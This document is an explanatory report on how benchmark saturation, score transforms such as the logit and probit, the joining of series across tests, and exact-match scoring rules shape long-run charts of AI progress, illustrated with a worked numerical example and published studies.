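# How benchmark S-curves shape long-run AI trend lines

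## Why benchmark scores follow S-curves and why series are joined

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside researchers run AI models on it and publish a score, usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. Because the questions stay the same from year to year, a later model's higher score is some evidence that models have improved, and many charts of AI progress plot these scores.

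A benchmark score can only move between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a model gets without the tested ability, which is zero on most programming tests and 25% from guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options. The ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice, and it is often below 100% because some questions are faulty or the answer key is wrong. Researchers call a test saturated once it no longer separates the best models. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

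So a line covering a longer period has to join several tests into a stitched series. Its bends and jumps may come from the models, or they may be artifacts, which are features produced by the measurement itself. It is hard to tell which without knowing the shape of a single test's curve.

### Counting the questions below a model's ability

A single number, C, represents each AI model's ability. Nobody observes C directly, so statisticians infer it from scores. Each question has a difficulty on the same scale. If we assume, crudely, that a model correctly answers every question whose difficulty is below its ability and fails all the others, its score is the number of questions below C.

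Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 12 have a difficulty below 0, 38 lie between 0 and 1, 38 between 1 and 2, ten between 2 and 3, and two above 3. A model that answers every question below its ability level scores 12% at ability 0, 50% at 1, 88% at 2 and 98% at 3. Each gain comes from the questions whose difficulty lies between the old ability and the new one. Most questions are of middling difficulty, so the score rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. In statistical terms, the curve is the cumulative distribution of the questions' difficulties. Evenly spread difficulties would give a straight line, and two clusters of difficulties would give two climbs with a flat stretch between them.

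Real models fail some easy questions and get some hard ones right. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, handles this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a probability. In the theory's simplest form, described in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), the chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve that passes through 50% where the model's ability equals the question's difficulty. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces this one-parameter version to Georg Rasch in 1960 and credits Frederic Lord, in 1980, with adding a second parameter for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The benchmark score is the average of the curves for all the questions, so its shape still depends on the spread of difficulties.

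Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to a whole benchmark at once:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

D is the difficulty of the test, the ability at which a model scores halfway between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% that is a score of 50%; on a four-option test with a ceiling of 95% it would be 60%. Changing D slides the curve sideways. The slope a sets how sharply the score rises with ability, and it is large when the questions are close together in difficulty and small when they are spread out. The logistic function σ is the link function here, the assumed curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. (Other links exist, and the logit, the inverse of this one, turns the curve back into a straight line.)

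The formula is smoother than actual tests. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulty range to run from 0 to 1. Eight of the 25 had at least one gap, a stretch with no questions, covering a tenth of the range or more. In AIME24, a competition mathematics set of 30 problems, the five widest gaps added up to half the range. A model whose gains all fall inside a gap can improve a good deal while its score hardly moves. Sun and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no number of repeat runs reveals an improvement narrower than the widest gap. The problem is worst in small tests, but even HumanEval, with 164 problems, has a gap of 0.165.

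### Sensitivity vanishes at both ends

How much does the score move when ability rises a little? Differentiating the formula gives the answer. With p for the score as a fraction,

sensitivity = a · p · (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls toward 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. For a test with a = 2, the sensitivity is 50 percentage points per unit of ability at a score of 50%, 21 points at 88%, about 3.9 at 98%, and 0.5 at 99.75%.

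Ho and colleagues give examples from both ends of the S-curve. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, even though GPT-2 was much stronger. At the top end, o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's later reasoning models, would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding.

The random error in a score also shrinks near the ends of the curve, but more slowly than the sensitivity does, so even a long test measures ability less precisely there. If the test has n questions and each behaves like an independent draw, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing that by the sensitivity gives the error in the ability inferred from the score, 1/(a√(np(1 − p))). With 100 questions and a = 2, the error is 0.1 units of ability at a score of 50%, nearly 0.4 at 98%, and a full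 unit at 99.75%. Psychometricians express the same idea with the test information function, which, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, measures how precisely a benchmark estimates ability at each point of the scale.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) make a related argument in *The Benchmark Ceiling* without assuming a logistic curve. They assume only that a question distinguishes between models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the frontier models, and less well the further its difficulty is from that level. As ability rises, the easy questions are the first to stop distinguishing between models, and the remaining information comes from the hard ones.

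### Two tests and a steady climb

The rest of this report uses a made-up example. The best model's ability starts at 0 in year 0 and rises by 1 unit a year. Test A has difficulty D = 1 and test B has D = 4. Both have slope a = 2, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

| Year | Ability C | Test A (D = 1) | Test B (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | under 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | under 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 2% |
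| 3 | 3 | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | over 99% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | over 99% | 88% |

The models improve at a steady rate over these six years, but scores on test A rise by 38 points in each of the first two years, then by 10, then by almost nothing. Someone who saw only test A would conclude that progress had stalled around year 3, while someone who saw only test B would see no progress for two years and then rapid gains.

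In the example, the curve of score against ability has the same shape as the curve of score against time only because ability rises steadily. If ability had stayed flat between years 1 and 2 and then resumed rising, scores on test A would have been 12, 50, 50 and 88%, with a plateau in the middle. If a single release had raised ability from 0 to 2, the score would have jumped from 12 to 88%.

An S-shaped score chart does not show whether ability grew steadily. Suppose a test with evenly spread difficulties, so that its score is proportional to ability, produced the same four readings of 12, 50, 88 and 98%. Growth in ability would then have slowed sharply in the last year. Only outside knowledge of the test's difficulties can distinguish this case from steady growth. Some people think that ability itself will level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves that a multiplicative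 model of progress with a sigmoid (S-shaped) link grows exponentially at first and then plateaus. It argues that, if the model is right, only new breakthroughs would keep the exponential growth going. An S-shaped score chart is not evidence for or against that view.

### How well real scores fit the shape

Ho and colleagues cite David Owen's 2024 paper, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, for the observation that scores follow a roughly sigmoidal path, both against the computing power used in training and against time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For five benchmarks, he took the frontier series (the best score to date at each point) and fitted three shapes to it against time: a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S that approaches its ceiling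 more gradually than it left its floor) and a straight line. He chose among them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so a lower value is better.

| Benchmark | Subject | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Lowest AIC | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
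| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | – |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | – |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |

These results support the S-curve less strongly than the smooth lines on such charts suggest. By the usual rule of thumb, an AIC difference below about 2 means little, and on MMLU and GSM8K all three shapes fall within that margin. The evidence for the S-curve is hardly stronger on HumanEval, where the fitted ceiling is 104%, which is impossible for a percentage of problems solved. Krakauer takes this ceiling to mean that the benchmark had not yet saturated. On MATH, the straight line has a clearly better AIC.

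Only on GPQA Diamond does an S-curve fit much better than a straight line, with an AIC about 13 points lower, and even that result is shaky. With eight data points, the standard small-sample correction to AIC adds about 24 points more to a four-parameter curve than to a line, which more than cancels the lead. A straight line cannot continue indefinitely because it would eventually pass 100%, but eight data points are too few to establish which shape fits better.

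Straight lines also fit well because a series that covers mostly the middle of an S-curve looks straight. The first three scores of test A, for example, are 12, 50 and 88%, which lie exactly on a straight line. The bends show only if someone keeps testing weak models near the floor and strong ones near the ceiling, but developers tend to stop reporting a test around the time it saturates.

Ho and colleagues had far more data, 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted the scores against estimated model ability instead of time. They compared the logistic curve with a clipped line, which rises straight from 0 to 100% and is flat on either side. The two fit about equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the clipped line. Some of that good fit is expected because the abilities were estimated from the same scores. The comparison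 supports the broad pattern of flat, steep, flat, but it gives no reason to trust the logistic's exact shape near the ends, which is the part a joined series depends on most.

### Why one test cannot cover a decade

If the useful range is scores between 5% and 95%, it is 5.9/a units of ability wide under the logistic formula. For tests A and B, that is just under three units, and so just under three years.

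Extending a benchmark's range to ten years would require lowering the slope to about 0.6 by spreading the questions thinly from very easy to very hard. A year of progress would then move the score by about 15 points in the middle of the range and 3 near the ends. The benchmark would need about 1,150 questions to match the precision that 100 questions give in the middle of test A.

That is affordable. It is harder to write questions in year 0 that will still be hard in year 10 and whose answers somebody can check. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty because experts are scarce, which is believable. The question writers would also struggle to tell how hard their hardest questions were. When every existing model scores near zero, all the scores fall on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their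 own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high for this reason.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that benchmarks have short lifetimes. The researchers tested whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 language-model benchmarks exceeded the noise in the scores. On their index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also counts benchmarks on which the top models have similar scores well below the maximum, which the researchers prefer to call stagnation. Saturation was common even among newer benchmarks. The saturated share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

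Reporting habits shorten the series further. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, fewer than half the cells contain a score. Early models have no scores on tests that did not yet exist, and developers seldom run later models on tests that every new model passes. Krakauer calls this changing set of tests a moving battery. No single benchmark gives useful scores across the whole period, so a long trend line has to join scores from several benchmarks.

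In the running example, the trend line switches from test A to test B between years 2 and 3. Over that year, the score on test A rises from 88 to 98% and the score on test B from 2 to 12%. Ability rises by one unit, as it does every year, but each score rises only 10 points, compared with 38 in its best years. The switch, called the join, therefore falls where both tests are least informative. To work out how far apart the tests are in difficulty, the analyst has to use bridge models, the few systems with scores on both.

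## Choosing a transform for the scores

In the running example, the best model improves at a constant rate, but test A's score rises by 38 points in each of the first two years and by 10 in the third. An analyst who wants the line to show that constant rate has to convert the percentages to another scale before joining any scores. The formula for this conversion, called a transform, stretches some parts of the range from 0 to 100% and squeezes others. It keeps the models in the same order but changes the distances between them, so it affects any claim about speed, slowdown or acceleration.

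### What counts as an equal step

Six scales come up repeatedly. With p for the score as a fraction, they are:

| Scale | Formula | Steps of equal size | 50 to 90% | 90 to 99% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | p | The same number of extra correct answers | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Log score | ln p | The same proportional rise in the score | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Log error rate | −ln(1 − p) | The same proportional cut in errors | 1.61 | 2.30 | 1.43 |
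| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) | The same multiplication of the odds | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | The same distance along a bell curve | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Clipped linear | p, strictly between 0 and 1 | As for the raw score, but 0 and 100% give only a bound | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probit of a score p is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The units differ from row to row, so only the last column can be compared across scales. Suppose a model family scores 50, 90 and 99% in three successive years. Its progress nearly stalls in raw points, slows a little in probits, is about steady in logits and speeds up on the log error scale.

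The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, which is 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. Logits are the logarithm of the odds, so the two steps are nearly equal in logits.

The logit is the log of the score minus the log of the error rate. Near the floor, nearly all of the change in the logit comes from the log score, so going from 1% to 2% counts as roughly a doubling of the score. Near the ceiling, it comes from the log error rate, so going from 98% to 99% counts as roughly a halving of errors and adds 0.70 logits, the same as going from 1% to 2%.

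Which end of the scale matters more depends on what the score is for. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts an autopilot, where perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of reliability counts, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. The log error rate suits the autopilot, and the log score suits the breakthroughs.

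All of this applies to percentages with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Multiple-choice scores first need a correction for guessing, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

### Why the logit straightens a logistic curve

Section 1's formula was p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = a(C − D). The share of wrong answers is then 1 − p = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). Dividing the first by the second gives odds of e^z, and taking the logarithm gives

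logit(p) = a(C − D)

The logit rises linearly with ability, by a for every unit of C, however high or low the model scores. On test A, with a = 2 and D = 1, the logits in years 0 to 4 are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. On test B, with D = 4, they are −8, −6, −4, −2 and 0. The two lines are 6 logits apart in every year, so an analyst can join them by adding 6 to every test B logit. No single constant would join the raw scores, because the gap between them over the same years is 12, 50, 86, 86 and 50 points.

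Here are test A's yearly gains on each scale. The clipped linear scale gives the raw figures.

| Scale | Year 0 to 1 | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Year 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, in points | 38.1 | 38.1 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Log score | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Log error rate | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| Logit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Probit | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

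The logit works best here because the example assumes a logistic curve. If scores instead followed a cumulative normal curve and ability rose by one standard deviation a year, a model starting at 50% would score 84, 97.7 and 99.9% in the next three years. The probit would rise in a straight line, but the logit would rise by 1.67, 2.09 and 2.85, an apparent acceleration caused only by the choice of transform.

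Real scores seldom show which curve is right. Between 10 and 90%, the logit is 1.6 to 1.7 times the probit, so the two charts look the same apart from the numbers on the axis. They differ noticeably only in the tails, because the normal curve approaches 0 and 100% faster than the logistic does. With enough data, the tails can show which curve fits better. Lewis notes that chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmarks have far fewer and noisier results near the ends, and in the data of Ho and colleagues even a clipped line fitted as well as the logistic.

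Another way to compare transforms is to test how well they help predict missing scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, then repeatedly hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from all the others. They did this on seven scales, converting each prediction back to percentages to measure the error. In validation runs, the prediction method they eventually chose had a median error of 5.20 points with logits, 5.29 with probits and 5.95 with raw scores. On the final hidden scores, logits and probits had nearly equal errors of 4.63 and 4.62.

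So a nonlinear scale helps, and the choice between logits and probits hardly matters. (The paper says the probit has the heavier tails, but the logit does.) Another scale replaced each score with its rank among the models on that benchmark, which discards the distances between scores. Its validation error was 5.39 points, barely worse than the logit's. However, the experiment is weak evidence about the tails, because a large error in logits near 99% is only a fraction of a point when measured in percentages.

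### Noise near 0 and 100%

The straight line has a price. A small change in p changes the logit by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the raw score's standard error from section 1, √(p(1 − p)/n), by that factor gives

standard error of the logit ≈ 1/√(n · p · (1 − p))

The standard error of a score in logits is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the fraction answered correctly. With 100 questions, it rises from 0.20 logits at a score of 50% to 0.71 at 98%, while the standard error of the raw score falls from 5 percentage points to 1.4. Going from 50 to 51 correct answers adds 0.04 logits, but going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, so one lucky guess near the top moves the transformed score more than 17 times as far.

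In the running example, a year of progress adds 2 logits, so an error of 0.71 logits equals more than four months of progress. For a score of 98%, the usual 95% range of two standard errors either way runs from about 92% to 99.5%, which spans about 17 months of progress. A kink in a logit chart is therefore weak evidence if it rests on a single model scoring near 98%.

The raw score measures ability just as poorly near the ceiling, as section 1 showed, so the logit does not create this uncertainty. No transform can both straighten the logistic curve and keep the noise constant. The arcsine of √p, for example, has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) at every score except the most extreme, but the logistic curve still bends on that scale, where test A's yearly gains are 0.43, 0.43, 0.22 and 0.08.

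Analysts who use logits should not give every point the same weight. The standard weight is n · p · (1 − p), where n is the number of questions and p is the score. This is the inverse of the logit's squared standard error, and it counts a score of 50% about 13 times as heavily as one of 98% on the same test. In an unweighted fit, the noisiest points, often from the newest and strongest models, can tilt the line.

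### Scores of exactly 0 or 100%

A model with a true success rate of 98% will get a perfect score on a 100-question benchmark about 13% of the time (0.98^100). The odds are then 100 to 0, so the logit is infinite. The probit and the log error rate also have no finite value at 100%. At 0%, the logit, the probit and the log score have no finite value.

One remedy is to clip the scores, that is, to move them slightly away from the ends before transforming them, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do. Another is to add a small number of imaginary right and wrong answers to every result. Laplace smoothing, in its usual form, adds one of each. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants do useful things the user has not asked for, uses logits smoothed in this way. The choice matters a good deal if a model that scored 98 out of 100 has a successor that scores 100:

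| Remedy | Logit for 98 of 100 | Logit for 100 of 100 | Gain | Years of progress in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one right and one wrong answer | 3.50 | 4.62 | 1.12 | 0.6 |
| Add half of each | 3.67 | 5.30 | 1.63 | 0.8 |
| Clip at 99.5% | 3.89 | 5.29 | 1.40 | 0.7 |
| Clip at 99.9% | 3.89 | 6.91 | 3.01 | 1.5 |
| Clip at 99.99% | 3.89 | 9.21 | 5.32 | 2.7 |

The same two extra answers count as anywhere from seven months to two years and eight months of progress, depending on the method. Clipping very close to the end of the scale changes the percentage least but produces the largest jump. Smoothing accounts for the test's length, which is useful because a perfect score on a longer test is stronger evidence. Adding one right and one wrong answer turns a perfect score into 6.91 logits on a 1,000-question test and 4.62 on a 100-question test. But smoothing also pulls all the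 other scores slightly toward 50%.

Dropping perfect scores is worse for a frontier series because it removes the record-holders. The cleanest approach is to skip the transform and fit the S-curve directly to the counts of right and wrong answers, which treats a perfect score as a lower bound on the model's ability. A model that gets 100 out of 100 probably has a true success rate above 97%, because at 97% it would get a perfect score only about one time in 20, but the result sets no upper limit. The clipped linear scale similarly treats a perfect score as a lower bound.

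### MMLU and MMLU-Pro on four scales

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with more answer options and more questions that require reasoning. If it is simply MMLU shifted up the difficulty scale, an analyst can continue an MMLU series by adding a constant to the MMLU-Pro results. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record up to August 2026, checked this with six models that had scores on both tests. He transformed both sets of scores with the same function g and fitted

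g(MMLU-Pro score) = α + β · g(MMLU score)

A slope β of 1 means that the two tests differ by a constant on that scale. The results were:

| Scale | Fitted slope β |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Linear (raw score) | 1.312 |
| Log score | 1.984 |

In logits or probits, MMLU-Pro looks like MMLU shifted by a constant, but in raw points models gain 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro for every point on MMLU. Joining the raw series by adding a constant would therefore make the line steepen by about 31% at the join, even with no change in the models' rate of improvement.

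A shift on the logit scale alone can produce this kind of pattern. If two logistic tests have the same slope and the second is one logit harder, a model family that goes from 70 to 90% on the easier test goes from 46 to 77% on the harder one. The slope of the harder test's scores against the easier test's is exactly 1 in logits, but 1.5 in raw points and 2.0 in log scores. The raw slope is above 1 because the easier test is nearing its ceiling while the harder one is in the steep middle of its curve.

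Costa makes clear that his data are too thin to show that the shift is real. The 95% confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the harder test could be anywhere from a fifth less responsive than MMLU to a sixth more. With six models, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.10 as reliably would take about 23 models if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. His fit also treats the MMLU scores as free of error, which tends to make slopes too low, and a plain logit does not adjust for the tests' different guessing rates, 25% on MMLU and about 10% on MMLU-Pro. The disagreement between the scales is a firm result, since all four slopes come from the same twelve scores.

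### Whether any scale is the right one

The logit makes two tests line up, but that is a weak reason to choose it. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so calculations with their slopes mean little. A typical benchmark combines many kinds of tasks. Its designers decide which tasks to include and where their difficulties cluster, and those decisions stretch some ranges of progress and compress others.

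The essay's main example is FrontierMath, the set of very hard math problems from section 1, whose first three tiers held 300 problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means that a model solves 60 more of them. A new training method may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill that it had lacked. The score is the same either way, so the two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the individual problems. Even the ranking of models is uncertain, because some models solve fewer of the easier problems than another model but more of the hardest.

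No transform can fix this, because a transform uses only the final percentage. On the made-up 100-question test in section 1, models of ability 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 12, 50, 88 and 98%. The three gains in logits are 1.99, 1.99 and 1.90, so the trend is close to a straight line. If the designers had written 50 more questions with difficulties between 2 and 3, the same four models would score 8, 33, 59 and 99%, and the gains would be 1.75, 1.04 and 3.95 logits. The added questions alone would make the chart show a slowdown followed by a leap.

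Lewis points out that in a statistical model that estimates ability from scores, the link function sets the distances between AI models by assumption. The data can support those distances only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores show which model is better but not by how much.

Lewis also relays a puzzle from Joel Michell, a critic of psychometrics. Suppose every question had a sharp cut-off, so that models above a certain ability always passed it and models below always failed. A model that passed the easiest ten questions would be better than one that passed nine, but the answers would not show how much better. The distances on a logistic scale therefore come from the models' inconsistency, and it seems odd that a test with sharper cut-offs should measure less. Lewis's partial answer is that a success rate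 carries more information than a single pass or fail, provided the inconsistency reflects ability and is not just noise.

These objections count against treating any transformed score as a measurement of ability, the way a thermometer reading measures temperature, but they count less against using transforms to make a chart less misleading. Lewis himself thinks the choice of link is a relatively minor problem for Epoch's index, where it changes the details but leaves the overall trend much the same. Some scales are also worse than others for reasons unrelated to the nature of ability. For example, test A's scores are 50% in year 1 and 88% in year 2. Extending the line by a year gives an impossible 126% in raw points and 155% on the log scale.

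Because scores are bounded, those two extrapolations can't be right, but this doesn't show which of the others is best. Costa makes the same point about the logit and the probit. From the same two scores, the log error rate predicts 97.2% for year 3, the logit 98.2%, and the probit 99.1%. These forecasts nearly coincide on a chart with a percentage axis, but they differ widely on when a system will fail no more than once in a thousand attempts. The probit line reaches 99.9% about halfway through year 3, the logit line a year later, and the log error line in year 5.

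## How scoring rules produce sudden jumps in ability

A scoring rule turns each answer into a mark before any transform is applied to the percentage score. It can change the shape of a trend line far more than the choice between logits and probits. Since 2022, researchers have debated how many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from the scoring rule.

### Jumps between one model size and the next

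*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In its charts of score against training compute, a family of models scores near the guessing rate until compute reaches some threshold, and then well above that rate. Extending the line through the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The paper lists dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks.

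The table below lists some of their best-known examples. Sizes are in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the last column is calculated from the compute figures in the paper.

| Test | Model family | Last size before the jump | First size after it | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 | 13 | 2 |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 | 69 | 5 |
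| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 62 | 540 | 9 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 | 175 | 14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 | 280 | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 | 70 | 66 |

The gaps in the last column matter because a gradual rise between two tested models would look the same on the chart as a sudden jump. For Chinchilla on MMLU, Wei and colleagues had no result between the model that scored at chance and the one that did much better, which used 66 times as much compute. Only the GPT-3 arithmetic result places the rise within a doubling of compute.

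The thresholds also depend on which models were tested. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not. Later, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. The table therefore records what some models did between 2020 and 2022, not the model size each task requires.

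### Ten tokens in a row

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. An exact-match rule gives one mark if the whole answer is right and nothing otherwise, so the expected score is

p × p × … × p = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the results are:

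| Accuracy per token | Exact match, raw score | Log score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | −6.93 | −6.93 |
| 70% | 3% | −3.57 | −3.54 |
| 80% | 11% | −2.23 | −2.12 |
| 90% | 35% | −1.05 | −0.62 |
| 95% | 60% | −0.51 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 90% | −0.10 | 2.25 |

When plotted against per-token accuracy, the raw score rises slowly at first and then steeply. The first 20 points of per-token accuracy add less than 3 points to the score, and the last 9 add 56. The log score curves gently in the other direction, rising by 0.17 per point of per-token accuracy at the start and 0.10 at the end. The logit follows a nearly straight line until per-token accuracy reaches 90%, then steepens. Per-token accuracy is a straight line only because it is also the horizontal axis.

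A trend line has time on its horizontal axis. In the running example, suppose test A marks single tokens, and a second test uses exact match to mark ten-token answers from the same models. Ability still rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Accuracy per token | Its logit | Exact match | Its log score | Its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | −2 | under 0.001% | −21.3 | −21.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.1% | −6.9 | −6.9 |
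| 2 | 88% | 2 | 28% | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 98% | 4 | 83% | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 6 | 98% | −0.02 | 3.7 |

The raw exact-match score rises from almost zero to 83% in two years. Its logit rises by 14.3, 6.0, 2.6 and 2.1 in successive years, so using the logit removes the false jump but makes progress appear to slow, which is also false. The log score shows an even stronger slowdown. Only the logit of the per-token accuracy rises steadily, by 2 a year.

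The logit fails here because p^L is not a logistic curve even when p is. When the score is near 1, the share of wrong answers is about L(1 − p), so the logit of exact match runs parallel to the per-token logit but lower by about ln L, or 2.3 for ten tokens. When the score is near 0, the logit of exact match is about L · ln p, so for ten tokens it changes ten times as fast as ln p. If the errors are independent, taking the tenth root of the score before the logit corrects this, because the root recovers p.

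Longer answers mostly delay the rise in score, and they steepen it less than the p^L formula makes it appear. In this example, the score takes 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% with single tokens, 1.6 years with ten, and about 1.5 with a hundred. The date it passes 50% changes much more, from year 1 with single tokens to about a third of the way through year 2 with ten and midway through year 3 with a hundred.

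The same thing happens in the model that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used to turn this objection into a theory. They started from scaling laws, the finding that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the loss is (N/c)^α for a model of N parameters, with c positive and α negative, then

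p = exp(−(N/c)^α) and exact match = exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

Multiplying by the answer length L has the same effect as making c larger. A longer answer therefore shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis of model size without changing its shape. The result looks like a sudden jump because existing models cover only part of the curve and the small ones appear to score exactly zero.

### When a small test turns 0.1% into zero

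A model with a 50% chance of getting each token right gives a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,024 attempts. On a test of 100 such questions, it scores zero 91% of the time. An evaluator would need about 3,070 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, and about five billion for the year 0 model in the table.

A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability. A model that scores 0 out of 100 could still have a true success rate of up to 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If answers are ten tokens long, its per-token accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 70%. In the running example, nearly all the progress of the first year and a half can fall within that range while the chart shows a flat line.

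No transform recovers this progress, because the information is missing from the score. Adding half a right and half a wrong answer, as in section 2, puts years 0 and 1 both at −5.3 logits and year 2 at −0.9. The chart shows no progress in the first year and a jump of 4.4 logits in the second, although the true logit rose by 14.3 and then 6.0.

Scoring tokens one at a time avoids the problem, since 100 ten-token answers contain 1,000 tokens. But it changes both the scoring rule and the amount of data, so if a jump disappears, either change could be responsible. Schaeffer and colleagues separated the two by keeping exact-match scoring and adding questions.

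### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and induced jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. When scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance is roughly L(1 − p), which is linear in p, and it fell smoothly as model size increased.

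Next they kept exact-match scoring and generated more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies. This result is the cleaner of the two because only the number of questions changed. It shows that at least some of the flat stretch came from having too few test questions.

The improvement may not be smooth, however. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so four data points can't rule out a sharp rise in that gap. They do show that the small models were improving before the supposed threshold.

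Schaeffer and colleagues examined scoring rules across all of BIG-Bench. They used an emergence score from earlier work, which divides the range of a series by the typical size of its steps. Five models scoring 1, 2, 1, 2 and 60% get an emergence score of 59, while five scoring 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60% get 4. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced high emergence scores. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives one mark if the correct option has the highest probability.

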